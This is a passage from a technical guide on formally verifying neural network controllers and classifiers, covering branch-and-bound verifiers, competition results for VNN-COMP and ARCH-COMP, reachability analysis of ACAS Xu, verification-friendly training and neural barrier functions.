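The tool that won the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with splitting in a method called *branch and bound*. It first computes a relaxed bound. If that doesn't settle the question, it picks a unit, splits the problem into a case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive, and computes a bound for each. It drops every case whose bound proves the property and splits the rest further, until no cases remain or it finds a counterexample.

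To prove y ≤ 2.5 in the small network, the search might split on h₁ first. If h₁ is inactive, y = h₂ ≤ 2, which proves this case. If h₁ is active, relaxing h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can reach 3, so the search splits again on h₂. Then y is either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and neither exceeds 2. The proof needs three final cases instead of four. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units, so a verifier can succeed only if it rules out nearly all of them in large groups.

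The α in the tool's name is the slope of the lines it uses as lower bounds. For z between −2 and 2, the line αz stays on or below ReLU(z) for any α from 0 to 1. With α = 1 for both units, the lower bound on the small network is y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, while α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. The best α varies by unit and property, so α,β-CROWN searches for it by gradient ascent. The β stands for weights that add to a bound what a split has established, such as that a unit's input is negative in the current case. The tool is fast in large part because graphics processors can bound many cases in parallel.

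A verifier can also split the input ranges. If it cuts the range of x₁ into [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], linear relaxation gives upper bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which again proves y ≤ 2.5. But no finite number of such cuts, in either input, proves y ≤ 2, because the piece that contains the corner (1, 1) always has a bound slightly above 2. Splitting works well for a network with five inputs, but for an image with 3,072 input values, halving each range once produces 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

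### Why no method is always fast

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly solve many problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause joins three terms with "or".

The translation from 3-SAT represents true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so for each variable x the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution if and only if some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that can always decide whether such an input exists can therefore decide 3-SAT.

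Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark built on this idea. It has 100 formulas of up to 100 variables, with answers the designer knew in advance. Three tools solved all 100. NP-hardness applies only to the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify.

The number of *unstable* units, which are active for some inputs in X and inactive for others, usually matters more. A stable unit is linear on X and needs no split. If x₁ ranges only from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.4 to 0.4, both units in the small network are always active, so y = 2x₁ and linear relaxation gives the exact answer without splitting. A smaller region X therefore makes the proof easier, but the result covers fewer inputs.

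One network can be much harder to verify than another that computes the same function. Suppose a ReLU unit's input z always lies between 0.5 and 3, so the unit is stable and always outputs z. Replacing that output with 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z), which also equals z, leaves the function unchanged but adds two unstable units. The Relusplitter benchmark makes networks harder to verify by destabilizing units in this way. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of its problems, and the next best tool solved 35%.

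Developers can also train a network to have tight bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one such image classifier. The classifier labelled 83.5% of the 10,000 test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% that noise of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel would not change the label. The tool reached no verdict on 658 images within 1,000 seconds.

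### What current verifiers can solve

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025 and one withdrew. The organizers ran the other seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools gained 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one.

α,β-CROWN reached a verdict on 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. It proved the property in 1,493 of them and found a counterexample in 1,082, so "solved" doesn't mean "safe". A benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, safeNLP, supplied 1,080 of the problems. Without it, the share is 92%.

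| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| CORA (images) | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 85% |
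| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| ViT (images, transformer) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |

The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. The tool solved every problem on networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, but under two thirds of the problems on transformers with about a thousandth as many parameters. VGGNet16 has more inputs than any other network in the table, but some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change.

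The percentages also depend on how the designers chose the problems. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, they removed the cases that a simple version of CROWN could already prove, so a verifier would do better on a random sample of images. In 131 of the 153 CORA benchmark problems that α,β-CROWN solved, the property was violated.

A tool that does well on one kind of network can fail on another. For example, nnenum solved all of ACAS Xu but only 13% of the CORA benchmark. A developer therefore has good reason to try more than one tool.

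### Wrong verdicts

Even a verifier that is sound in theory can have bugs in its code, and some of the tools are not designed to be sound. Rounding can make a counterexample found on one machine fail narrowly on another, so the organizers counted errors in two ways. One count accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organizers reran it. The other allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

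| Tool | Regular problems solved | Wrong or unsupported verdicts, exact check | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

(The solved counts are those under the exact check.)

The exact check probably understates the errors. All 50 problems in one benchmark, SoundnessBench, had counterexamples, some deliberately hard to find, so every "safe" verdict on it was suspect. NeuralSAT gave 12 such verdicts and CORA gave 18, and all 30 verdicts earned points under the exact check.

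On CIFAR-100, NNV ranked first under the exact check, with 190 "safe" verdicts on 200 problems. But α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. With the tolerance, the organizers counted 19 of NNV's verdicts as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell to zero. A likely reason for the wrong verdicts is that NNV uses a statistical method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

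Verification tools support an "unsafe" verdict with an input that anyone can run through the network, but they usually give no evidence that others can check for a "safe" verdict. Kaulen and colleagues set a long-term goal for tools to also output a proof that a much simpler program could check.

Such proofs may soon matter more, because AI coding agents now help write verifiers. In the 2026 competition, eleven teams entered and the organizers ranked 13 tools on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 3,618 problems in all. α,β-CROWN won again, and second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within the tolerance no longer counts against another tool's "safe" verdict, so error counts from the two years would not be comparable.

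### Finding every unsafe input

A counterexample shows that a policy can fail, but not how widely. If outputs above 1.5 are unsafe in the small network, the unsafe inputs form three adjoining polygons that cover 14% of the square of possible inputs. A developer who knows where these polygons are could collect more training data there or make the agent hand over control whenever its input falls inside them.

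Computing such a map exactly is even harder than finding one counterexample. It is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Marzari and colleagues compare an exact method with three approximate ones. VCAS is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that move vertically. In Dubins rejoin, one aircraft has to rejoin another in formation.

| Task | Method | Unsafe region covered | Approximation error | Time |
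|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, PREMAP is about 500 times faster than the exact method. The two ProVe methods are faster still because they accept a small error. (Marzari helped to develop both, and the figures come from his own work.)

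A map with 90.8% coverage is useful for debugging, but it doesn't support a guarantee. If the agent hands over control only in the regions on the map, it still acts unsafely in the 9.2% that the map misses. A guarantee needs a map that contains every unsafe input, even if it also contains some safe ones. Methods for building such maps exist, but Marzari and colleagues report that they don't scale well to large policies.

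### Recurrent policies, transformers and language models

A *recurrent* policy has a memory that it updates at each step, so its decision depends on past steps as well as the current observation. Verifying one decision means showing that it is safe for every memory a real history could produce, and that set of memories is hard to describe. Suppose a robot's memory holds two numbers between −1 and 1, and every real history makes one the negative of the other. A verifier that uses only the two ranges has to allow for both being 1. If moving forward is unsafe and the policy does it whenever the numbers add up to more than 1, the verifier reports a violation that can never happen.

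Existing methods avoid this problem by following the memory for a fixed number of steps, reducing it to finitely many states, or assuming that the environment's dynamics are known. Marzari and colleagues regard the general problem as open.

*Transformers*, the networks behind current language models, are hard to verify for a different reason. Their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and passes the results through a curved function, the softmax. Splitting a ReLU's input range once makes it exactly linear on each part, but a curved function never becomes linear no matter how many times it is split, so some error always remains. α,β-CROWN can handle such functions, but verification remains hard even on the simplified ViT benchmark. Its networks have only two or three layers, with one standard component replaced by a simpler one, and the allowed noise is just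 1/255 per pixel. They label only about 60% of images correctly, and the best tool solved 62.5% of the problems. Transformers with very few inputs are easier to verify. Three tools solved every problem in a benchmark of five-input image generators, some of which are transformers.

A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times the size of the larger ViT network. The property is also hard to specify. A proof that the model behind the bill-paying agent never starts a payment without confirmation would need an X containing every conversation in which the customer has not confirmed, and nobody knows how to describe that set as ranges of numbers. Y is also hard to define, unless the rule concerns something as definite as the start of a payment command.

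Of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP comes closest to language. It uses sentences from two datasets, one of people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot and one of medical questions. Each sentence is reworded in multiple ways, and a language model is used to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers. X is the smallest box that contains all the rewordings of a sentence, and the property is that a classifier with 128 hidden units gives every point in the box the right label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647.

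Even the 433 proofs apply to points in a box, not to sentences. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model that turned sentences into those points. Still, a verified classifier of this size could serve as a filter in front of a larger model, as the designers suggest.

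### Settling for a probability

When a developer cannot prove a property for every input, they can try to bound the probability of an unsafe output. This requires a distribution over inputs. If the small network's inputs are uniformly random, the probability of an output above 1.99 is 0.25%, so a tester who draws 300 random inputs has a 47% chance of seeing no such output.

SobolBox, one of the competition's tools, spreads its samples evenly and then moves from the most promising ones towards more extreme outputs. If all the extremes it finds are safe, it reports the network as safe. Its developer describes this verdict as high-confidence but unsound. On safeNLP, 403 of its 816 "safe" verdicts were wrong under the count with tolerance.

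Other methods give an explicit probability. PROVEN, from 2019, combines linear bounds with an assumed distribution of the noise to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a violation. PT-LiRPA, which Marzari and colleagues developed in 2025, also extends linear relaxation but doesn't assume a particular kind of noise. *Conformal prediction*, the statistical method in NNV, runs the network on sample inputs and computes a range that has a chosen probability of containing the output for a new input, if that input comes from the same distribution as the samples. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size.

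None of these probabilities protects against someone who chooses the input. A fraudster who controls what the agent reads can search for one of the 0.25% of inputs that cause a failure.

*Randomized smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, does cover deliberately chosen inputs, but it changes the policy. The agent makes many copies of its input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on them, and takes the action the network chooses most often. If the network chooses an action with probability p greater than one half under this noise, then no change to the original input of length less than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter which action is most likely, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, that length is 0.58. A change of 1/255 in every one of 3,072 pixels has length 0.22, so the result would cover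 all the noise in the ViT benchmark.

This works for large networks because it only requires running them. But p is estimated from samples, so the result holds with high confidence, not certainty. The agent also has to run the network many times for each decision. The guarantee applies only to the action chosen by the vote, so it doesn't cover the original network if the developer deploys it without the vote.

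## Proving safety over a sequence of decisions

Verifiers have often checked that the ACAS Xu networks advise a turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is straight ahead and approaching. Suppose a network alternates between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn every second. Each decision passes this check, but the turns cancel out and the aircraft flies almost straight at the intruder. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that a proof of safety must also cover how the aircraft responds to the advice and how the advice may change later.

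Such a proof concerns the *reachable set*, all the states the system can get into from given starting states. The system is safe if this set contains no unsafe state. When there are finitely many states, a model checker can list the reachable set exactly. A vehicle's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a verifier has to enclose the reachable states in simpler sets that it can compute with.

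### Following the system forwards

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor with a wall 2 m to each side of the centre line. Its state x is its distance from that line in metres, negative on the left. At each step the policy computes a sideways correction u, and the robot's next position is x + u. The policy is a network with two ReLUs:

u = ½ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(x).

This equals −x/2, so each step halves the distance to the centre line, and a robot that starts within 1 m of the line never hits a wall. A verifier that uses forward reachability tries to prove this in four steps:

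1. Enclose the starting states in a simple set, here −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.
2. Bound the network's output on that set, as for a single decision. Here −0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.5.
3. Advance the dynamics by adding every possible u, and any disturbance such as a slipping wheel, to every x in the set. Here the result is −1.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5.
4. Check that the new set contains no unsafe state, then return to step 2 with the new set.

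If the sets stay clear of the walls up to some final step, called the *horizon*, no run from the starting states can hit a wall before then. An overlap with a wall is inconclusive, as it is for single decisions.

In this example the proof fails at the second round, where the enclosure grows to ±2.25 m although the true range has shrunk to ±0.25 m. The bounds on u were exact, but step 3 introduced an error by combining x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the network outputs −0.5 at x = 1. Linear relaxation preserves part of u's dependence on x. If x lies between −r and r, the relaxation keeps u within r/4 of −x/2, so the next position lies within ±0.75r.

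| Steps | True range | With linear relaxation | With separate ranges for x and u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 m | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 | ±0.5 m | ±0.75 m | ±1.5 m |
| 2 | ±0.25 m | ±0.56 m | ±2.25 m |
| 5 | ±0.03 m | ±0.24 m | ±7.6 m |
| 10 | ±0.001 m | ±0.06 m | ±58 m |

The errors compound because each round starts from the previous round's enclosure. Realistic systems also have nonlinear dynamics, so the verifier loses precision when enclosing both the network's outputs and the system's motion. It also has to enclose the motion between decisions, since a robot can hit something and bounce back before its next decision.

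The verifier can prove more steps safe by splitting the starting set. If it cuts the range from −1 to 1 into 20 equal pieces and follows each separately, even the crude method proves nine steps safe instead of one. But each further step requires 1.5 times as many pieces, and for a system with four state variables, cutting each range into 20 produces 160,000 pieces. The verifier can also analyze several steps as one large problem, which preserves the links between them but takes longer to solve.

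### Working back from the unsafe states

A verifier can also search backward from the unsafe states for states that lead to them. If the robot is about to hit the right-hand wall for the first time, it must still be inside the corridor, with x + u ≥ 2. Anywhere in the corridor, u is at most 1, so x must be at least 1. But when x is between 1 and 2, u is at most −0.5, so x must be at least 2.5, which is outside the corridor. So no position inside the corridor leads to the right-hand wall, and by symmetry none leads to the left-hand one.

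This argument uses the same separate ranges that failed when working forwards, but it proves safety for any number of steps because no earlier states are left to examine. If some had remained, the verifier would have made them its new target and stepped back again.

The two rounds of this argument correspond to two sets that *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) distinguishes. The *backreachable set* contains the states from which some permitted action leads to the target, and the *backprojection set* contains the states from which the network's own action leads there. Equations of motion can often be run backwards, but a network usually cannot, since many inputs may give the same output. The verifier therefore computes the backreachable set first, then bounds the network's output on it to narrow down the backprojection set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural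 Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) repeats this narrowing for systems with nonlinear dynamics, searching within each estimate to find the next.

When disturbances are possible, the verifier has to distinguish states that *may* lead to the target from states that *must*. To prove that a robot avoids a wall, it needs every state that may lead there, and its estimate can safely include extra states. To prove that the robot reaches its charger, it needs states that must lead there, so its estimate can leave some out but cannot include any from which the robot might miss the charger. An estimate limited to states that must lead to the target, such as the ones in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), cannot prove that the robot avoids the wall, because a state it leaves out might still lead there.

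Backward analysis is especially useful when an agent's possible paths split. Suppose a robot passes a pillar on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. A single convex set around both groups of paths also contains the pillar, so the forward proof fails. The verifier may still find, by working back from the pillar, that none of the starting positions leads to it. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) describes such a case, where only the backward method can certify that the robot is safe.

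A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one, because it has to solve the forward problem with the starting state unknown. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use a verifier that follows the system forwards for most of the horizon and works back from the unsafe states for the rest. The system is safe if none of the forward sets overlap the unsafe states and the last forward set doesn't overlap any of the backward sets. On a 20-step benchmark they used 15 forward steps and 5 backward, and on a 50-step one they used 47 and 3. They report that combining the two directions improves on forward analysis alone.

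### Looking for collisions in ACAS Xu

Engineers stored the advice of ACAS Xu in a large table, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into the 45 networks. The system uses one network for each combination of its previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Earlier analyses of the whole system covered only small sets of starting situations.

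In 2022 Bak and Tran tried to prove that the system prevents collisions under all its operating conditions. They counted a collision whenever the two aircraft were at the same altitude and within 500 ft of each other. Each encounter started with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, just outside the system's range. Every second, the system advised either no turn or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

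The assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft using the system followed all its advice immediately, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. Real conditions are harder, so the system should at least be safe under these.

Bak and Tran modified the system to round the state before running a network, rather than analyzing the networks layer by layer. At first they rounded to steps of 500 ft in position, 100 ft/s in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. All states that round to the same values then produce the same advice, so running the network once shows what that advice is, whatever the network's size or design.

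They then worked back from the collisions. They divided the unsafe states into

Combining 4 positions, 11 own speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 options for the previous advice, and 2 options for whether flight is level gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions.

For a fixed rate of turn, the equations of motion are linear, so the program could calculate the exact set of states the aircraft might have been in one second earlier. It ran the networks on every rounded state in that set and kept only those where the networks advised the turn that led to the collision. It repeated this until no earlier states remained or it reached a valid starting state.

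In most runs the program found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the starting states in the original system, without rounding, and the aircraft collided there too.

In one encounter, the system's own aircraft flew at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In a second encounter, the system caused the collision. An aircraft flying at 114 ft/s had already cleared the path of an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 ft/s, and the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the intruder flew at only 390 ft/s. Shortly before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the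 network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

Since many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With finer rounding (250 ft and 50 ft/s), they proved that the rounded system was safe. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s the proof failed, and with further refinement they found a collision in the original system at 964 ft/s.

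### What simulation missed

An earlier evaluation of the networks had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size for level flight and another 100 for encounters in which the vertical distance between the aircraft was changing. They drew starting states at random from the full range of operating conditions and made the same idealized assumptions as in their proof.

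| | Level flight | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own speed in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Own speed in a collision found by working backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

An average of 0.07 means about seven collisions in 150 million runs. If collisions occur independently, a single batch would have had about a 93% chance of containing none. In the level-flight collisions, the system's own aircraft averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder 998 ft/s. The paper's text reverses the two speeds, but its figures are clear. Random testing therefore found the most common kind of failure and missed failures at more unusual speeds.

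Simulations can still show how often collisions happen in realistic traffic, which the backward search cannot. The earlier evaluation, which used a statistical model of how aircraft actually manoeuvre and included sensor noise, estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000 per encounter. But a system that reduces the total number of collisions can still cause some that would not otherwise have happened, as with the intruder approaching from behind.

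### What the aircraft proof covers

The proof for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s holds for any length of time, because the search continued until no earlier states remained. It covers all headings and all intruder speeds up to 1,200 ft/s. But ACAS Xu is meant for unmanned aircraft, and 1,000 ft/s (about 1,100 km/h) is faster than an airliner cruises.

The proof also applies only to the rounded system. Without rounding, the networks may give different advice at some states, and refining the rounding cannot completely rule this out. Bak and Tran prove that repeated refinement eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one, but showing that the rounded system is safe doesn't establish that the original is. A developer can make the proof apply to the deployed system by including the rounding in it, probably with a small loss in performance.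 The system would then behave like a large lookup table, which the networks replaced, without needing the storage for one.

A more serious gap is that the proof checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly towards each other, each at 1,200 ft/s, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 ft in that time. The collision zone is 1,000 ft across, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the motion between checks by enlarging the sets.

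*UR4NNV* (2024) tested a new verifier on the same 45 networks, but again on ten properties of single decisions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) studied related networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, with a method whose proofs cover an unlimited length of time. It argues that earlier closed-loop tools cannot prove safety over the whole region where a collision is avoidable, because of their approximation errors.

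ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for closed-loop verification, also includes a vertical system among its benchmarks. Its rule is that the aircraft must stay out of the collision zone for ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses within the advice. Some tools cannot follow every choice, so they are allowed to assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Under the second assumption, two tools proved safety for one of four initial rates of climb and found collisions for the other three. Their proofs for that one rate do not establish the full rule, because an acceleration that at first keeps the aircraft farther from the intruder could lead to different advice and a later collision.

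### What the tools could prove in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. No controller had more than 1,000 units or more than five hidden layers, and the horizons ranged from 0.4 to 40 seconds. The table shows the results and computing times of the three tools that attempted the most benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
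|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 5 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Airplane | 2 s | Violation found | Violation found | Violation found |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 1 s | No verdict | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Smaller starting set only |
| Navigation, normal training | 6 s | Proved, 411.6 s | Proved, 134.9 s | Not proved |
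| Navigation, trained to be verifiable | 6 s | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22.5 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | Smaller starting set only | No verdict | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | No verdict | No result | Smaller starting set only |

The fourth tool, immrax, has results for only six problems. It treats the controller as updating continuously, whereas in the benchmarks the controller updates at intervals and holds its output in between. This difference changed the result for the single-pendulum problem. The other three tools proved that the controller brings the pendulum into the required range within half a second, but immrax found a run that arrives too late. The network and the rule were the same, so the proof depends on how often the controller is assumed to update.

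Trying more than one tool helps, as it does with single decisions. CORA did not determine whether the first double pendulum controller was safe, but two other tools proved that it was. One of them, CROWN-Reach, did so by dividing the starting set into 225 pieces. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour, while CORA took half a minute.

No tool proved the cart-pole or docking benchmarks for the full starting set. The cart-pole controller must balance a pole on a moving cart and makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, so errors have many steps over which to accumulate. CORA succeeded with each starting range cut to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the starting set's original volume.

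In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches another spacecraft. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure of the reachable states grew too large to prove anything. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set probably contributes too. At the closest starting distance, the fastest starting speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an error of 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach proved that the rule holds after halving the range of starting speeds, which leaves a much wider margin.

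The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the returning tools solved essentially the same problems. The main improvement was speed. For example, JuliaReach's time on the first double pendulum controller fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Training a policy that is easier to verify

The two navigation controllers in the table differ only in their training. Both have two hidden layers of 64 units and must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster than the first, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times faster.

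Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) describe the method behind this kind of controller in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At each training step, they surround the observed state with a box containing every reading possible within a given sensor error. They pass the whole box through the policy network, as a verifier would, to get a set that encloses all the actions the policy might take. Training then increases the expected reward of the action at the set's centre and penalizes the set's width. The resulting policy responds similarly to similar readings, so a verifier's enclosures grow more slowly.

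A common alternative is to train the policy against individual sensor errors chosen to do the most damage. In experiments by Wendl and colleagues, this protected policies against the kind of attack used in training, but it did not improve the worst-case performance that CORA could prove over ordinary training. Policies trained on sets could still be verified with sensor errors up to nine times larger.

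Training on sets seems to make a policy easier to verify with other tools as well as CORA. This matters because some of the researchers also develop CORA, and a policy trained with its methods might have been easy only for CORA to verify. When tested, JuliaReach and NNV could verify the navigation controller only if it had been trained on sets, although NNV took 1,903 seconds.

In the navigation task, training on sets took almost twice as long as ordinary training. A version that also passes the sets through the network that estimates future reward took about five times as long. The policies can be overcautious, and one trained to fly a simple quadrotor reached its target height more slowly than the others. The method does not guarantee a safe policy, so a developer still has to verify it afterwards. Current verification tools cannot handle more complex simulated robots, so Wendl and colleagues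 could only test those policies against attacks.

An earlier approach, *Verification in the Loop* (2021), considers the whole sequence of decisions during training. It computes the system's reachable set under the current controller and uses the result to improve that controller. This more directly targets the property the developer wants to prove, but it brings all the difficulties of computing reachable sets, described above, into training.

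### Shortening the horizon or shrinking the starting set

If retraining is impossible or doesn't help enough, the developer can prove a narrower claim, such as safety from a smaller set of starting states. The system then has to check that its state is inside that set before the agent takes control. This is practical for a spacecraft that can slow down before it begins docking, but less useful if the set is tiny. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor benchmark only after dividing the width of six starting ranges by 100, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. A quadrotor would almost never start inside that set.

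A shorter horizon leaves less time for errors to accumulate, but the proof also covers less time. A proof that a car keeps its distance for five seconds doesn't rule out a crash in the sixth. JuliaReach needed only half a second for its five-second proof, so a car could in principle compute a new proof from its current state before the five seconds are up. It would then need a safe action to fall back on whenever the new proof fails.

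A proof about one step can sometimes guarantee safety for any number of steps. In the corridor, linear relaxation shows that a robot within 1 m of the centre line is within 0.75 m after one step. Being within 1 m of the line is therefore an inductive invariant, so a robot that starts there never hits a wall.

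## Barrier functions and shields

An inductive invariant was easy to find for the corridor robot because its state is a single number. When the state has many variables, the set the system must stay inside can have a complicated shape. A *barrier function* B describes this set by giving every state a number that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside. If B meets three conditions, the system never leaves the set. This guarantee has no time limit, and the developer doesn't need to compute the reachable states step by step to get it.

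### Three conditions on a barrier function

Suppose the state x changes continuously at a rate f(x), which already includes the effect of the policy's actions. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give these conditions:

1. B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
2. B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
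3. Wherever B(x) = 0, B is decreasing as the system moves.

With one variable, B changes at the rate B′(x) × f(x), where B′ is the slope of B. With several variables, the rate is the sum of these products, one for each variable.

Suppose the corridor robot now steers continuously, with sideways velocity f(x) = −x in metres per second. The walls are still at ±2 m, and the robot starts within 1 m of the centre line. The function B(x) = x² − 2 is 2 at the walls and at most −1 in the starting states. It is zero at x = ±1.41, where it changes at the rate 2x × (−x) = −4. To hit a wall, the robot would have to raise B from below zero to above it. Because B changes continuously, it would have to cross zero while rising, which the third condition rules out.

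A candidate can fail even though the system is safe. Suppose the floor slopes unpredictably and adds a sideways push w of up to 1.5 m/s in either direction. At x = 1.41, the strongest push moves the robot outwards at 0.09 m/s, so B(x) = x² − 2 breaks the third condition. But beyond 1.5 m the steering is stronger than any push, so the robot never reaches a wall. B(x) = x² − 3 proves this, because it is zero at ±1.73 m, where the robot always moves inwards. Any function x² − c with c between 2.25 and 4 works.

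### Learning a barrier

With many variables, it is hard to guess a formula for B, so researchers often train a neural network to serve as B. The usual method is a loop:

1. Train the network on sampled states, penalizing it wherever it breaks a condition.
2. Ask a verifier whether any state at all breaks a condition.
3. If the verifier finds such a state, add it to the samples and return to step 1. If it proves that there is none, the network is a valid barrier.

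In the example with the sloping floor, the verifier might reject x² − 2 and return the state x = 1.41. Retraining on that state would move the zero points outwards. The proof depends only on the last verification, so careless training can waste time but cannot make the result unsound. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes this pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier as unintuitive but effective on a surprising variety of problems. But the loop may never finish if the network is too small to represent a barrier or the verifier runs out of time.

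Verification is harder here than for a single decision. To check the third condition, the verifier has to bound the network's slope as well as its output, then multiply the slope by the dynamics.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues avoid the loop by applying the set-based training from the previous section to the barrier itself. The training loss can be zero only if all three conditions hold everywhere, so a loss of zero completes the proof. They tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine variables, training each barrier from ten random starting points, and compared it with other tools, including FOSSIL, which uses the loop. The table shows four of the systems.

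| System | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s, 100% succeeded | 0.1 s, 100% |
| Peruffo | 6 | 3.1 s, 100% | 12.2 s, 70% |
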